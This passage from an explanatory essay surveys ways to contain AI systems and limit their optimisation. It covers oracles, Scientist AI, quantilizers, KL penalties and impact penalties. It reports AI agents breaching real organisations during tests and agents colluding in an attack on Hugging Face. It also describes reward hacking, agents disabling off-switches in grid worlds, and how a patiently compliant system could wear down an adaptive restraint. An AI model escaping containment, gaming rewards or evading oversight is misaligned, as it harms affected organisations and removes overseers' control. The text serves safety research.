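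Later that month Anthropic disclosed failures of its own. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three of the company's models had got into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

Bostrom's warning about boxes fits these cases well. The barriers had openings that the developers didn't know about, and the systems inside found them. The gaps that OpenAI found in its own systems in September suggest that such openings are common. The tripwires were also slow. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

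The cases fit his treacherous turn less well. The developers had asked these models to hack something, and METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. The agents pursued a mundane goal further than anyone had intended. This offers little reassurance about containment, which has to work whatever a system's reason for escaping.

A handful of incidents can't establish a scaling trend. Companies ran more agents in 2026 and gave them harder tests, so some accidents would have become more likely even if each model had been no better at escaping. A fair comparison would put weaker and stronger models in the same faulty box. Still, a fault like this can go unnoticed for a long time if the systems inside are too weak to exploit it. Months without an escape may therefore be due more to the system's limits than to the box's security, so developers can't assume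 that the same box will contain the next system.

### What a strict rule guarantees

The bank's limit of £100 a day doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. Even a superintelligence can't change the result when a program compares two numbers or two labels. If the program works as its designers intended and the AI can act only through it, the rule will still hold as the AI becomes more capable. No classifier offers this assurance, because a more capable attacker can find inputs that it misclassifies.

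Much depends on those two conditions. People wrote the checking program and set up the machine it runs on, and they can make mistakes in both. The failures of 2026 were of this sort. The labels also have to be right. A more capable system is better at finding mistakes in the program, the setup and the labels, so a rule's logic may still work for more capable systems when its implementation doesn't.

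A rule also doesn't prevent harm done within its limits, and a limit of £100 a day still allows £36,500 a year. FIDES and PRUDENTIA assume that the user, the tools and the main model are trustworthy and that only outside data can be hostile, so they protect a well-meaning agent from bad instructions. If the main model itself had bad aims, its decisions would still be labelled "trusted" as long as it had read no untrusted data, and it could use any tool the user had given it. Information-flow control would still stop it from sending labelled secrets directly to the wrong people, unless the rules let trusted decisions override that limit, as PRUDENTIA's do.

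Strict rules tend to fail abruptly. An AI that gets past the bank's software can take everything in the account, and one that escapes its box can reach anything on the network it is connected to. Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what an AI can reach if it gets past the barrier. If the account holds only £100, the AI can take at most £100. If a test machine stores no passwords and has no cable to the outside, a program that escapes onto it can do little more. Each limit also removes something the agent could have used, so developers have to decide what a task needs before they know how the agent will do it.

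## Systems that answer questions but do not act

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It has no tools of its own, so people have to carry out its recommendations, and they can refuse. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers and act on them. Even an accurate answer can do harm, and a capable oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its readers, or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

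### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year. If a trusted oracle announces that the bank is in serious danger, depositors will rush to withdraw their money and the chance will rise to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are therefore both correct, because the first leaves depositors calm and the second starts the run.

Developers who want accurate forecasts can use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting what it really expects. One such rule penalises the square of the error. Let $F$ be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and let $o$ be the forecast, so that the penalty is $(F-o)^2$. If the chance of failure is $p$ and the oracle correctly forecasts $p$, its expected penalty is

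$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The expected penalty is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%, so the oracle's penalty is about a fifth as large if it causes the run. It doesn't have to lie or aim to harm the bank to get the lower penalty. When several forecasts would each come true, this rule gives the lowest expected penalty to the one that leaves the least doubt about the outcome.

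Warnings create the opposite problem. If an oracle predicts that a dam will burst and engineers respond by repairing it in time, the prediction turns out to be false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want such self-negating predictions. An oracle that loses reward whenever a warning works has an incentive not to give warnings.

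### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle" that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle has answered, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

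$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. It would give the bank a 5% chance of failing. It would also predict that the dam will burst, which is what the engineers need to know.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network as the oracle, on a simulated market of 26 companies. If people saw the oracle's prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. When people saw a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the network had no incentive to find it. Its error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others. The experiment illustrates the reward rule but doesn't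 test whether the rule would restrain a capable system, because such a simple network couldn't have manipulated anyone.

The design limits what people can ask. They must state the question precisely enough for a machine to score the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. They also can't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. People also lose the answers that are erased, though *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

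In theory, the counterfactual oracle is robust to scaling up. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would escape if it benefited from doing so, and they design its incentives so that it doesn't benefit. A weak oracle just makes poor forecasts.

The design can also tolerate some erased answers leaking out before the oracle gets its reward. In the bank example, the oracle would do better by causing a run only if about 96% of the erased answers leaked. In the simulated market, a 1% leak would raise the best-scoring prediction by only about 0.1%. But these figures assume that the oracle can gain no more than a slightly better score. If it could use one leaked message to gain control of its reward for years, even a rare leak might be worth exploiting.

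A more basic difficulty is that the reward rule protects people only if the trained system pursues that reward. The system might instead learn to pursue accuracy in general, including the accuracy of answers that people read. It would have the same reason as before to start the run, and the erasures would not stop it.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but allows only answers from a fixed list. The amount of information in one choice among 1,024 equally likely options is

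$$\log_2 1{,}024=10\text{ bits}.$$

A ten-bit answer carries about as much information as two random letters of the alphabet. That is too little for a persuasive speech or the code of a computer virus, but every item on the list the system chooses from still has to be safe. If the list contains 1,024 molecules for a laboratory to make and one of them is a nerve agent, ten bits are enough to choose it.

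Small answers can also add up to a dangerous one. Suppose people consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, and split a choice among 1,024 options between two oracles that each choose from 32. Each half may be harmless even if some combinations are dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check and reward the first oracle's answer before running the second. If nobody can check half an answer, the two oracles could collude. A single oracle raises the same problem if it optimizes for its rewards over many questions, so each reward has to depend only on the current question.

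Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-confirming forecasts. The answer to "Will this bank fail?" takes only one bit, but a "yes" could start a run on the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Such questions can still ask for things that people can recognise but not define. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, people could fund the oracle's choice along with a random one and reward the oracle according to how much its choice outperforms the other.

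The yes-or-no answers in FIDES can carry very little information. Its results support limiting answers in this way, though FIDES was built to resist malicious emails rather than a scheming model.

If every answer on the list is safe, the limit holds however capable the oracle becomes, but if even one is unsafe, the failure can be abrupt. The design also gives up most of what a more capable system could offer. A better oracle might choose the right molecule more often, but it could never propose one that its users hadn't thought of.

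### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general ability doesn't have to come from a single very capable system, which is how an oracle is usually imagined. In his model of "comprehensive AI services", many systems each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and one of the tasks is developing new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including improving AI technology, without any one system pursuing its own goals in the world.

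Drexler's main example is translation. Good translation requires knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but a translation program turns one text into another and stops. He therefore wants to limit the task rather than the knowledge. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that developers can't neatly separate an AI's capabilities, because one network with knowledge of every subject could still perform a bounded task each time someone uses it.

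Engineering design is a harder case because it involves planning. Drexler divides it among systems that discuss the client's needs, turn them into technical specifications, generate and test designs, and screen the results, while people decide what to build. None of these systems has the task of improving itself or changing the world.

Drexler also considers advisers that might manipulate their clients. Suppose an adviser can suggest an excellent plan worth 100, which the client has a 50% chance of accepting, or a flashy one worth 60, which the client has a 95% chance of accepting. If rejected advice is worth nothing, the expected values are 50 and 57, so an adviser optimised for results will suggest the flashy plan. Drexler proposes optimising advisers for the result assuming the client accepts. The excellent plan then scores 100 and the flashy one 60, and the adviser gains nothing by being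 persuasive. He warns that competition may undo this, because clients may prefer the adviser with the more appealing message.

People could also have several oracles check one another, if the oracles don't collude. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile when there are many systems with different knowledge and roles, when they can't see each other's actions, and when any one critic can expose a deception. Large numbers alone don't prevent collusion, since hundreds of OpenAI agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents could exchange messages, and the attack didn't need all of them. The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler's argument, but it suggests that developers have to create his conditions deliberately and check that they hold.

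People can replace a faulty service without rebuilding everything else, so the arrangement may fail gracefully. Faults in the connections between services are harder to contain. Drexler acknowledges that services working together could behave like an agent that nobody designed, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thinks the services would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and that someone will probably build one unless others prevent it.

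### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues identify three ingredients of dangerous agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025): intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They want to build a "Scientist AI", a powerful predictor that would keep the intelligence, greatly limit the ability to act, and have no goals.

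It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. It doesn't settle on the best theory but averages over all of them:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T).$$

Here $Y$ is a possible answer, $X$ the question, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and is simple. Suppose two theories fit equally well, and an action has a 40% chance of causing harm under the first and no chance under the second. The average is 20%, enough for a cautious operator to forbid the action. An ordinary network might learn only the second theory and predict no harm.

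In practice, a neural network has to approximate this sum because there are far too many theories to list. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in particular domains. It argues that more computing power should bring the system closer to the one correct answer, making it more accurate and safer. If so, the method would scale unusually well, but nobody had built such a system.

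#### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal case. Under its training method, if someone writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the training data record that this person made the claim, and the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the system explain what people write without adopting their goals or beliefs. The paper lists requirements for converting text into this form but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

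Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The data are fixed before training starts, so the predictor can't improve its score by causing a bank run. It can still predict that a particular announcement would lead to a run. If either of two forecasts would come true once given, ordinary code chooses between them using criteria that people wrote and can inspect. These criteria could favor the forecast in which the bank survives.

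A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident. To bound this risk, Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and $C$ the greatest factor by which training increases that share. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\leq C\times R.$$

If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times as common, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, but leaves empirical testing to future work.

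The argument that $R$ is small assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The predictor also acts as a guardrail, withholding an answer if it estimates that releasing it would be too dangerous. A harmful plan would have to get past that check repeatedly. If a plan needed 40 false assurances of safety, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring, the probability of all 40 would be $10^{-40}$. But this calculation doesn't hold if the errors share a cause, such as a hidden goal or a missing fact about a disease, either of which could produce all 40.

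Bengio and colleagues reply that training gives the predictor no reason to develop the hidden goal. They set aside honest errors caused by missing data, and their guarantee is relative to what one could reasonably conclude from the data, not to the truth. Uncertainty should help the system fail gracefully by making it cautious, but if nothing in the data points to a hazard, the predictor may recommend something dangerous and then approve it when acting as its own guardrail.

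The case is so far theoretical. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the system. In September 2026, Canada promised LawZero C$150 million and Germany promised €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested another kind of risk predictor and found that consulting forecasts doesn't reliably make agents safer.

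### Whether a system can be useful without being an agent

All these proposals assume that people can get much of the benefit of advanced AI from systems that don't act. This is plausible for some work. A researcher who wants to know which of several drugs is most likely to work, and which experiment would settle the question, may need only good probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could greatly speed up science while people carry out the experiments.

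Other work consists mostly of acting. Suppose fixing a large program takes 500 steps, and a person needs two minutes to read and carry out each answer. The job would take nearly 17 hours of that person's time, while an agent could do it unattended. Companies would pay a great deal to save that time, and the leading companies of 2026 are selling agents. An owner who only wants to make money might prefer an agent that needs no supervision. Christiano saw the same problem in systems that wait for orders.

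Drexler replies that people can give up control of fast, routine decisions while keeping control of important ones. A missile's guidance system has to react faster than a person can, but a government has time to choose a strategy. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options. The AI services he proposes may include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. Including agents makes the proposal more competitive, but the system then does more than answer questions, and its safety depends on how well people set those bounds.

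Bengio's group also allows for agents, with a Scientist AI serving as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent might propose installing a software patch, and a Scientist AI would forecast the consequences before other controls allowed or blocked it. The predictor doesn't have to compete with agents in this role, since it makes them safer to use. But the 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and it will probably be less capable until someone pays to train it on the scale of the leading models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to do so.

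Even a predictor that nobody intends to use as an agent can easily become part of one. A short program can ask it what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The program needs only a goal and a means to act, because the predictor supplies the intelligence. Honest answers don't prevent harm, since an accurate prediction of what a ruthless fraudster would do next is also a good plan for fraud.

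The 2025 paper describes this loop and proposes that another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger. The 2026 paper adds that an agent's goals are easier to inspect when they are in ordinary code than when they are hidden in a network, which helps developers who want to be careful. But the 2026 guarantee covers neither agents built around the predictor nor deliberate misuse, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and also call for laws and treaties. Such laws would be hard to enforce against the loop, because it takes only a few lines of code and looks much like the programs researchers would write to automate harmless experiments.

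## Limiting how hard, how widely and how far ahead a system optimises

Companies that build agents can still limit how an agent pursues its goal. They can have it settle for a good plan instead of searching for the best one, penalise it for changing much else, or train it to look only one step ahead. Yudkowsky describes limits on effort and impact as hybrids of alignment and limitation, because they make the AI want or try to do less. Such an agent isn't trying to get around its limits, as a confined agent might be. But the restraint works only if developers succeed in building an agent that tries to do less.

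### Why proxies fail under strong optimisation

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train systems on a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates it. Let $U$ be an action's score on the proxy, $V$ its true value and $X$ the error, so that

$$U=V+X.$$

Picking the action with the highest $U$ usually works well when a system compares a few ordinary actions, but a system that searches billions of them is also searching for large values of the error $X$. If large errors are easier to find than large benefits, the chosen action's high score will come mostly from error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this optimisation amplification, because strong optimisation can turn a small flaw in a proxy into systematic exploitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions an agent that learned to get a high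 score in a racing game without completing the course.

Giving the system a small job doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky's example is the broomstick in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* supposes that the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by a deadline, and 0 otherwise. This goal looks harmless because it involves only one cauldron and a short time, and no outcome is better than a full cauldron.

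But the broomstick maximises expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full, and it can never be certain of that because its cameras or memory might be faulty. If it is 99.9% sure, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure. Its utility function doesn't penalise effort, so it fetches the bucket. Each bucket raises the probability by less than the one before, but always by something, so the broomstick works as hard as it can.

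Arbital uses the word "task" only for a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited space and time. The broomstick's job would become a task if any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron were acceptable. A system that works this way, called a satisficer, can choose a plan, carry it out and stop. However, flooding the workshop would also fill the cauldron, so the rule still allows excessive effort, though it no longer requires it. A part of the system could also cause trouble on its own, for example by trying to improve the use of memory without limit.

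Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) adds that a satisficer might rewrite itself as a maximiser, because a maximiser would also meet the satisficer's 95% standard. He wants "mild optimisation", which he lists as an open problem. A mildly optimising AI that has to paint one car pink would do the job reasonably well and then stop. It also wouldn't approve of building another AI that tries harder.

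### Choosing from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits effort in a measurable way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would use whatever strategy it expected to make the most money. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a base policy, a trusted source of ordinary behaviour such as a model that imitates human traders. It ranks the actions the base policy might take by their proxy scores and keeps the top-scoring actions that make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's behaviour. It then picks one of these actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as the base policy.

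If $b(a)$ is the probability that the base policy takes action $a$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $b(a)/q$ if the action is well inside the best fraction. An action on the boundary gets a smaller probability, and all the others get none. The quantilizer's probability $p(a)$ is therefore never more than $b(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

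$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\;\leq\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's.

Suppose that one in ten million of human traders' actions crashes the market, and that $q$ is 0.01. Then at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's actions will crash it. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if all the market-crashing actions are among the best 1% by proxy score, which is quite possible if crashing the market is profitable. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of a crash is at most about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the human traders. If crashing the market were the most profitable action, a maximiser would do it at the first opportunity.

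The bound holds however well the system ranks the actions and however inaccurate the proxy is, so it is robust to scaling up. But it does depend on the base policy. If the base policy is a poor imitation of a trader and crashes the market once in 100,000 times instead of once in ten million, the quantilizer may do so once in 1,000 times. A quantilizer is therefore not robust to scaling down, although a slightly worse imitation makes the bound only slightly worse.

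People might trust a base policy more than a proxy because they forget different things when producing each. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some possible failures out of a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. It adds that the quantilizer gives the best guaranteed minimum of true value when the proxy's only error is leaving out some harms. Quantilization suits some jobs better than others, because the distant effects of ordinary actions can be enormous and hard to trace. If the base policy's own expected harm is large, a bound of 100 times that harm isn't reassuring.

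The calculation for 10,000 actions also assumes that a single action causes the harm, and that the base policy's risk stays at one in ten million in every situation the quantilizer reaches. The risk can grow more when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a harmful plan requires five particular actions in a row, and a human would take each with a chance of one in 1,000. The human would then carry out the whole plan by accident once in $10^{15}$ attempts. A system that quantilizes each step separately could raise the chance of each action to one in ten, and the chance of the whole plan to one in 100,000, which is ten billion times the human's risk. If the system instead ranked whole plans and sampled from the best 1%, the risk would still be only 100 times the human's, but the system would need a good model of how people make whole plans.

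When the fraction $q$ is 1, the quantilizer copies the base policy, and when $q$ is one in ten million, the bound in the stock-market example allows a crash every time. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) regard both the fraction and the base policy as difficult to set. Developers of a very capable system are also under pressure to lower $q$. If people would make a brilliant trade only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that usually made this trade would need a $q$ of about one in a billion, and the bound would then be useless. Quantilizers with a safe $q$ can therefore perform worse than maximisers, as imitation does.

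### Best-of-n and KL penalties

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to get a similar effect. The system draws $n$ candidate actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest proxy score. The harm from the chosen action can't exceed the total harm from all $n$ candidates, and the expected total is $n$ times the base policy's expected harm. Choosing the best of 100 candidates therefore gives the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$.

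The invented planner that drew plans at random and had a flawed checker choose among them was a best-of-$n$ system. One plan in 100,000 was harmful, so the bound on the risk was 10% for 10,000 plans, and the actual risk was almost that high. For a million plans the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. If $n$ is too small, though, the system does little better than its base policy.

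When developers train a language model with human feedback, they usually use a KL penalty instead. KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training, and training looks for a new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

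The sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets how much the system pays for it. According to *Q-Probe* (2024), the policy that does best on this measure gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}.$$

*Q-Probe* also shows that a system can approximate this policy without changing the base model, by drawing many candidates and picking one at random, weighted by $e^{U/\beta}$.

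If $\beta$ is 1 and one action scores ten points more than another, the new policy multiplies the first action's probability relative to the second by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Halving $\beta$ raises the factor to about 485 million, so a small error in choosing $\beta$ can change the policy a lot. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ never makes any action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original policy. A KL penalty sets no such limit for individual actions, because it penalises the average change, and an action that remains rare adds little to the average.

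Kwa and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. Wealth is heavy-tailed, because a few people are thousands of times richer than average, but height isn't.

Suppose that for any $t$ above 1, the base policy has a one in $t^2$ chance of taking an action whose error is greater than $t$. A modified policy takes such actions with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. These actions add at least 10 to the average score, however large $t$ is. If $t$ is 1,000, they make up 1% of actions and the KL divergence is about 0.08. If $t$ is a million, they make up one action in 100,000 and the divergence is about 0.00015. With rarer and more extreme errors, the policy can therefore get the same extra reward for almost no penalty. Nearly all its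 actions are the same as before, so its users gain nothing.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base model as small as you like. If the true value is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, the policy is no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The policy could also be much worse than the base model if the exploited actions do damage.

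The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still produce something useful. They also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises the true value as far as you like.

They tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers. One was based on Pythia and had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling, with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts written by another language model looked light-tailed. Most of the other evidence also pointed to light tails, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would overrate. A model that produced the best such text in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence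 of 13.35 but gain only about 0.026 in reward, so the penalty would discourage that particular exploit.

These results are encouraging for present practice, but they cover only two reward models. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with human feedback has worked as well as it has. Tails might also be heavier for an agent that earns reward from profits, since a few investments can return thousands of times what they cost. A reward with a fixed maximum would prevent catastrophic Goodhart of this kind.

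If $\beta$ is too high, the system learns little, and if it is too low, performance can get worse as training goes on. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which true performance began to fall once the divergence grew too large. Developers who can't detect reward hacking may not know when they have reached that point. Farquhar and colleagues also object that the distance from the base policy isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

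A more accurate proxy would reduce the need to limit optimisation. Combining the scores of several reward models can help, but *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this reduces hacking without eliminating it, because the models share systematic errors. Redundant safeguards have the same weakness when they all miss the same problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends limiting a policy's drift while also improving its reward, because a bad reward is still bad under weaker optimisation, and very strong optimisation can defeat even a reshaped reward.

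### Penalising side effects

An agent that doesn't try very hard may still do a lot of damage if the easiest method is destructive. Developers can discourage this with an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score when it makes large changes to the world. This is one way to build the cautious system Yudkowsky had in mind, which would avoid all unnecessary side effects.

He lists several ways this could go wrong. The agent might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, alter people's brains so they don't notice what it did, or undo the benefits of its own work. An agent that minimises its impact is still optimising, and may search hard for flaws in the definition of impact.

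*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines an action's impact as how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. It gives the example of a factory robot with a mistake in its reward function. If the mistake sends the robot to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and try again, but if the robot breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Losing the machine would hinder many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

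Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't actually pursue. For each goal $i$, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the total reward it could earn if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and from then on did its best to achieve that goal. It compares this with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the total if it did nothing at this step. If $R$ is the ordinary reward, the agent maximises

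$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals and could earn 10 on each if it did nothing now. A shortcut would break a machine and reduce one of these totals to 4. The fraction is $6/30$, or 0.2. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the experiments, the penalty for the shortcut is 0.134. The robot will take the shortcut only if doing so earns at least that much more than a route with no side effects.

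The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without being penalised, because escaping shutdown preserves its ability to do almost everything. Counting gains also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

#### What to compare an action with

Turner and colleagues tested several versions of AUP in five small grid worlds, using randomly chosen auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner in one world, bumping into a person in another, and disabling its own off-switch in a third. In the fourth, it had to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. In the fifth, it had to leave a moving pallet alone.

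| Agent | What it did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Trapped the crate, hit the person, disabled the off-switch |
| Full AUP | Nothing |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | Disabled the off-switch, stopped the pallet |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | Put the vase back on the belt |
| AUP, counting only losses of ability | Disabled the off-switch |
| AUP without a model of delayed effects | Disabled the off-switch |

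The choice of baseline caused some of the oddest failures. An agent that compares the world with its starting state will resist any change, even the movement of a clock's hands, so it stopped the pallet. When the baseline was instead a world in which the agent never acted, the vase broke in that world, so an intact vase counted as a continuing impact. The agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

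Full AUP avoids both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. It counts the rescue once and has no reason to undo it. This baseline assumes that doing nothing is acceptable, which isn't true of every job. If an AI driving a car round a bend does nothing, the car leaves the road, so steering counts as having an enormous impact.

Delayed effects are another difficulty. In the off-switch test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. If it looked only one step ahead, it could do nothing now and still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting and disabling the switch immediately seemed almost equally good. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1 under the default settings, but 250 if the agent compared disabling it with actually being shut down. The full version avoids this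 mistake by using a model to predict effects several steps ahead.

When $\lambda$ was too low, the agents in the tests began to have side effects. When it was above 1, they never finished tasks that ended at the goal, because finishing left them unable to do anything else. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is a sensible way to fail gracefully, provided that the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. A more capable agent might become dangerous first if it found a harmful plan that the formula rates as a small change.

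In tiny grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that designers needn't list every kind of damage. But the method doesn't limit how often an agent will do harm in a larger world.

#### Impact penalties for language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language-model agents. Calculating what an agent could achieve on many other goals is impractical for such systems, so several weaker models score each possible action instead. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from those of a designated safe action, such as doing nothing. The system also adjusts $\lambda$ after every step, according to

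$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at that step (from 0 to 1), $\alpha$ is the average harm the operators will accept, and $\eta$ controls how fast the system adjusts. The system becomes more cautious when harm is above $\alpha$ and less cautious when it is below.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm will come down to the target or below, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the safe action is always harmless, that the penalty can grow large enough to force the agent to choose it, and that the system observes the harm it has done. The guarantee may be weak until many steps have passed. If $\lambda$ has to rise by 1 to force the safe action and $\eta$ is 0.1, the average may exceed the target by 11 percentage points over 100 steps, but by only about 0.1 percentage points over 10,000.

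The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. In one game, the unrestrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was slightly higher, at 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not much above the 35.0 that the agent earned by always choosing the safest action. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so these rates depend on what that model classed as a violation.

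Restraint reduced performance more in a programming test, in which the agent sometimes had instructions to sabotage its most thorough solution. Without restraint, the system used sabotaged code in 55% of cases and solved 29.0% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it used sabotaged code in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the agent's least thorough attempt, which was never sabotaged, solved 12.0%.

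Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after harm has happened, which is too late if the first failure is a disaster. The rule also loosens the restraint after every harmless step. With $\eta=0.1$ and a target of 5%, 200 harmless steps in a row would lower $\lambda$ by 1.0, while its peak in the game at that target averaged 0.82. A system that behaved well while waiting for an opportunity could therefore remove the restraint completely. The method is better suited to frequent, minor harms that people can observe.

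### Rewarding one step at a time

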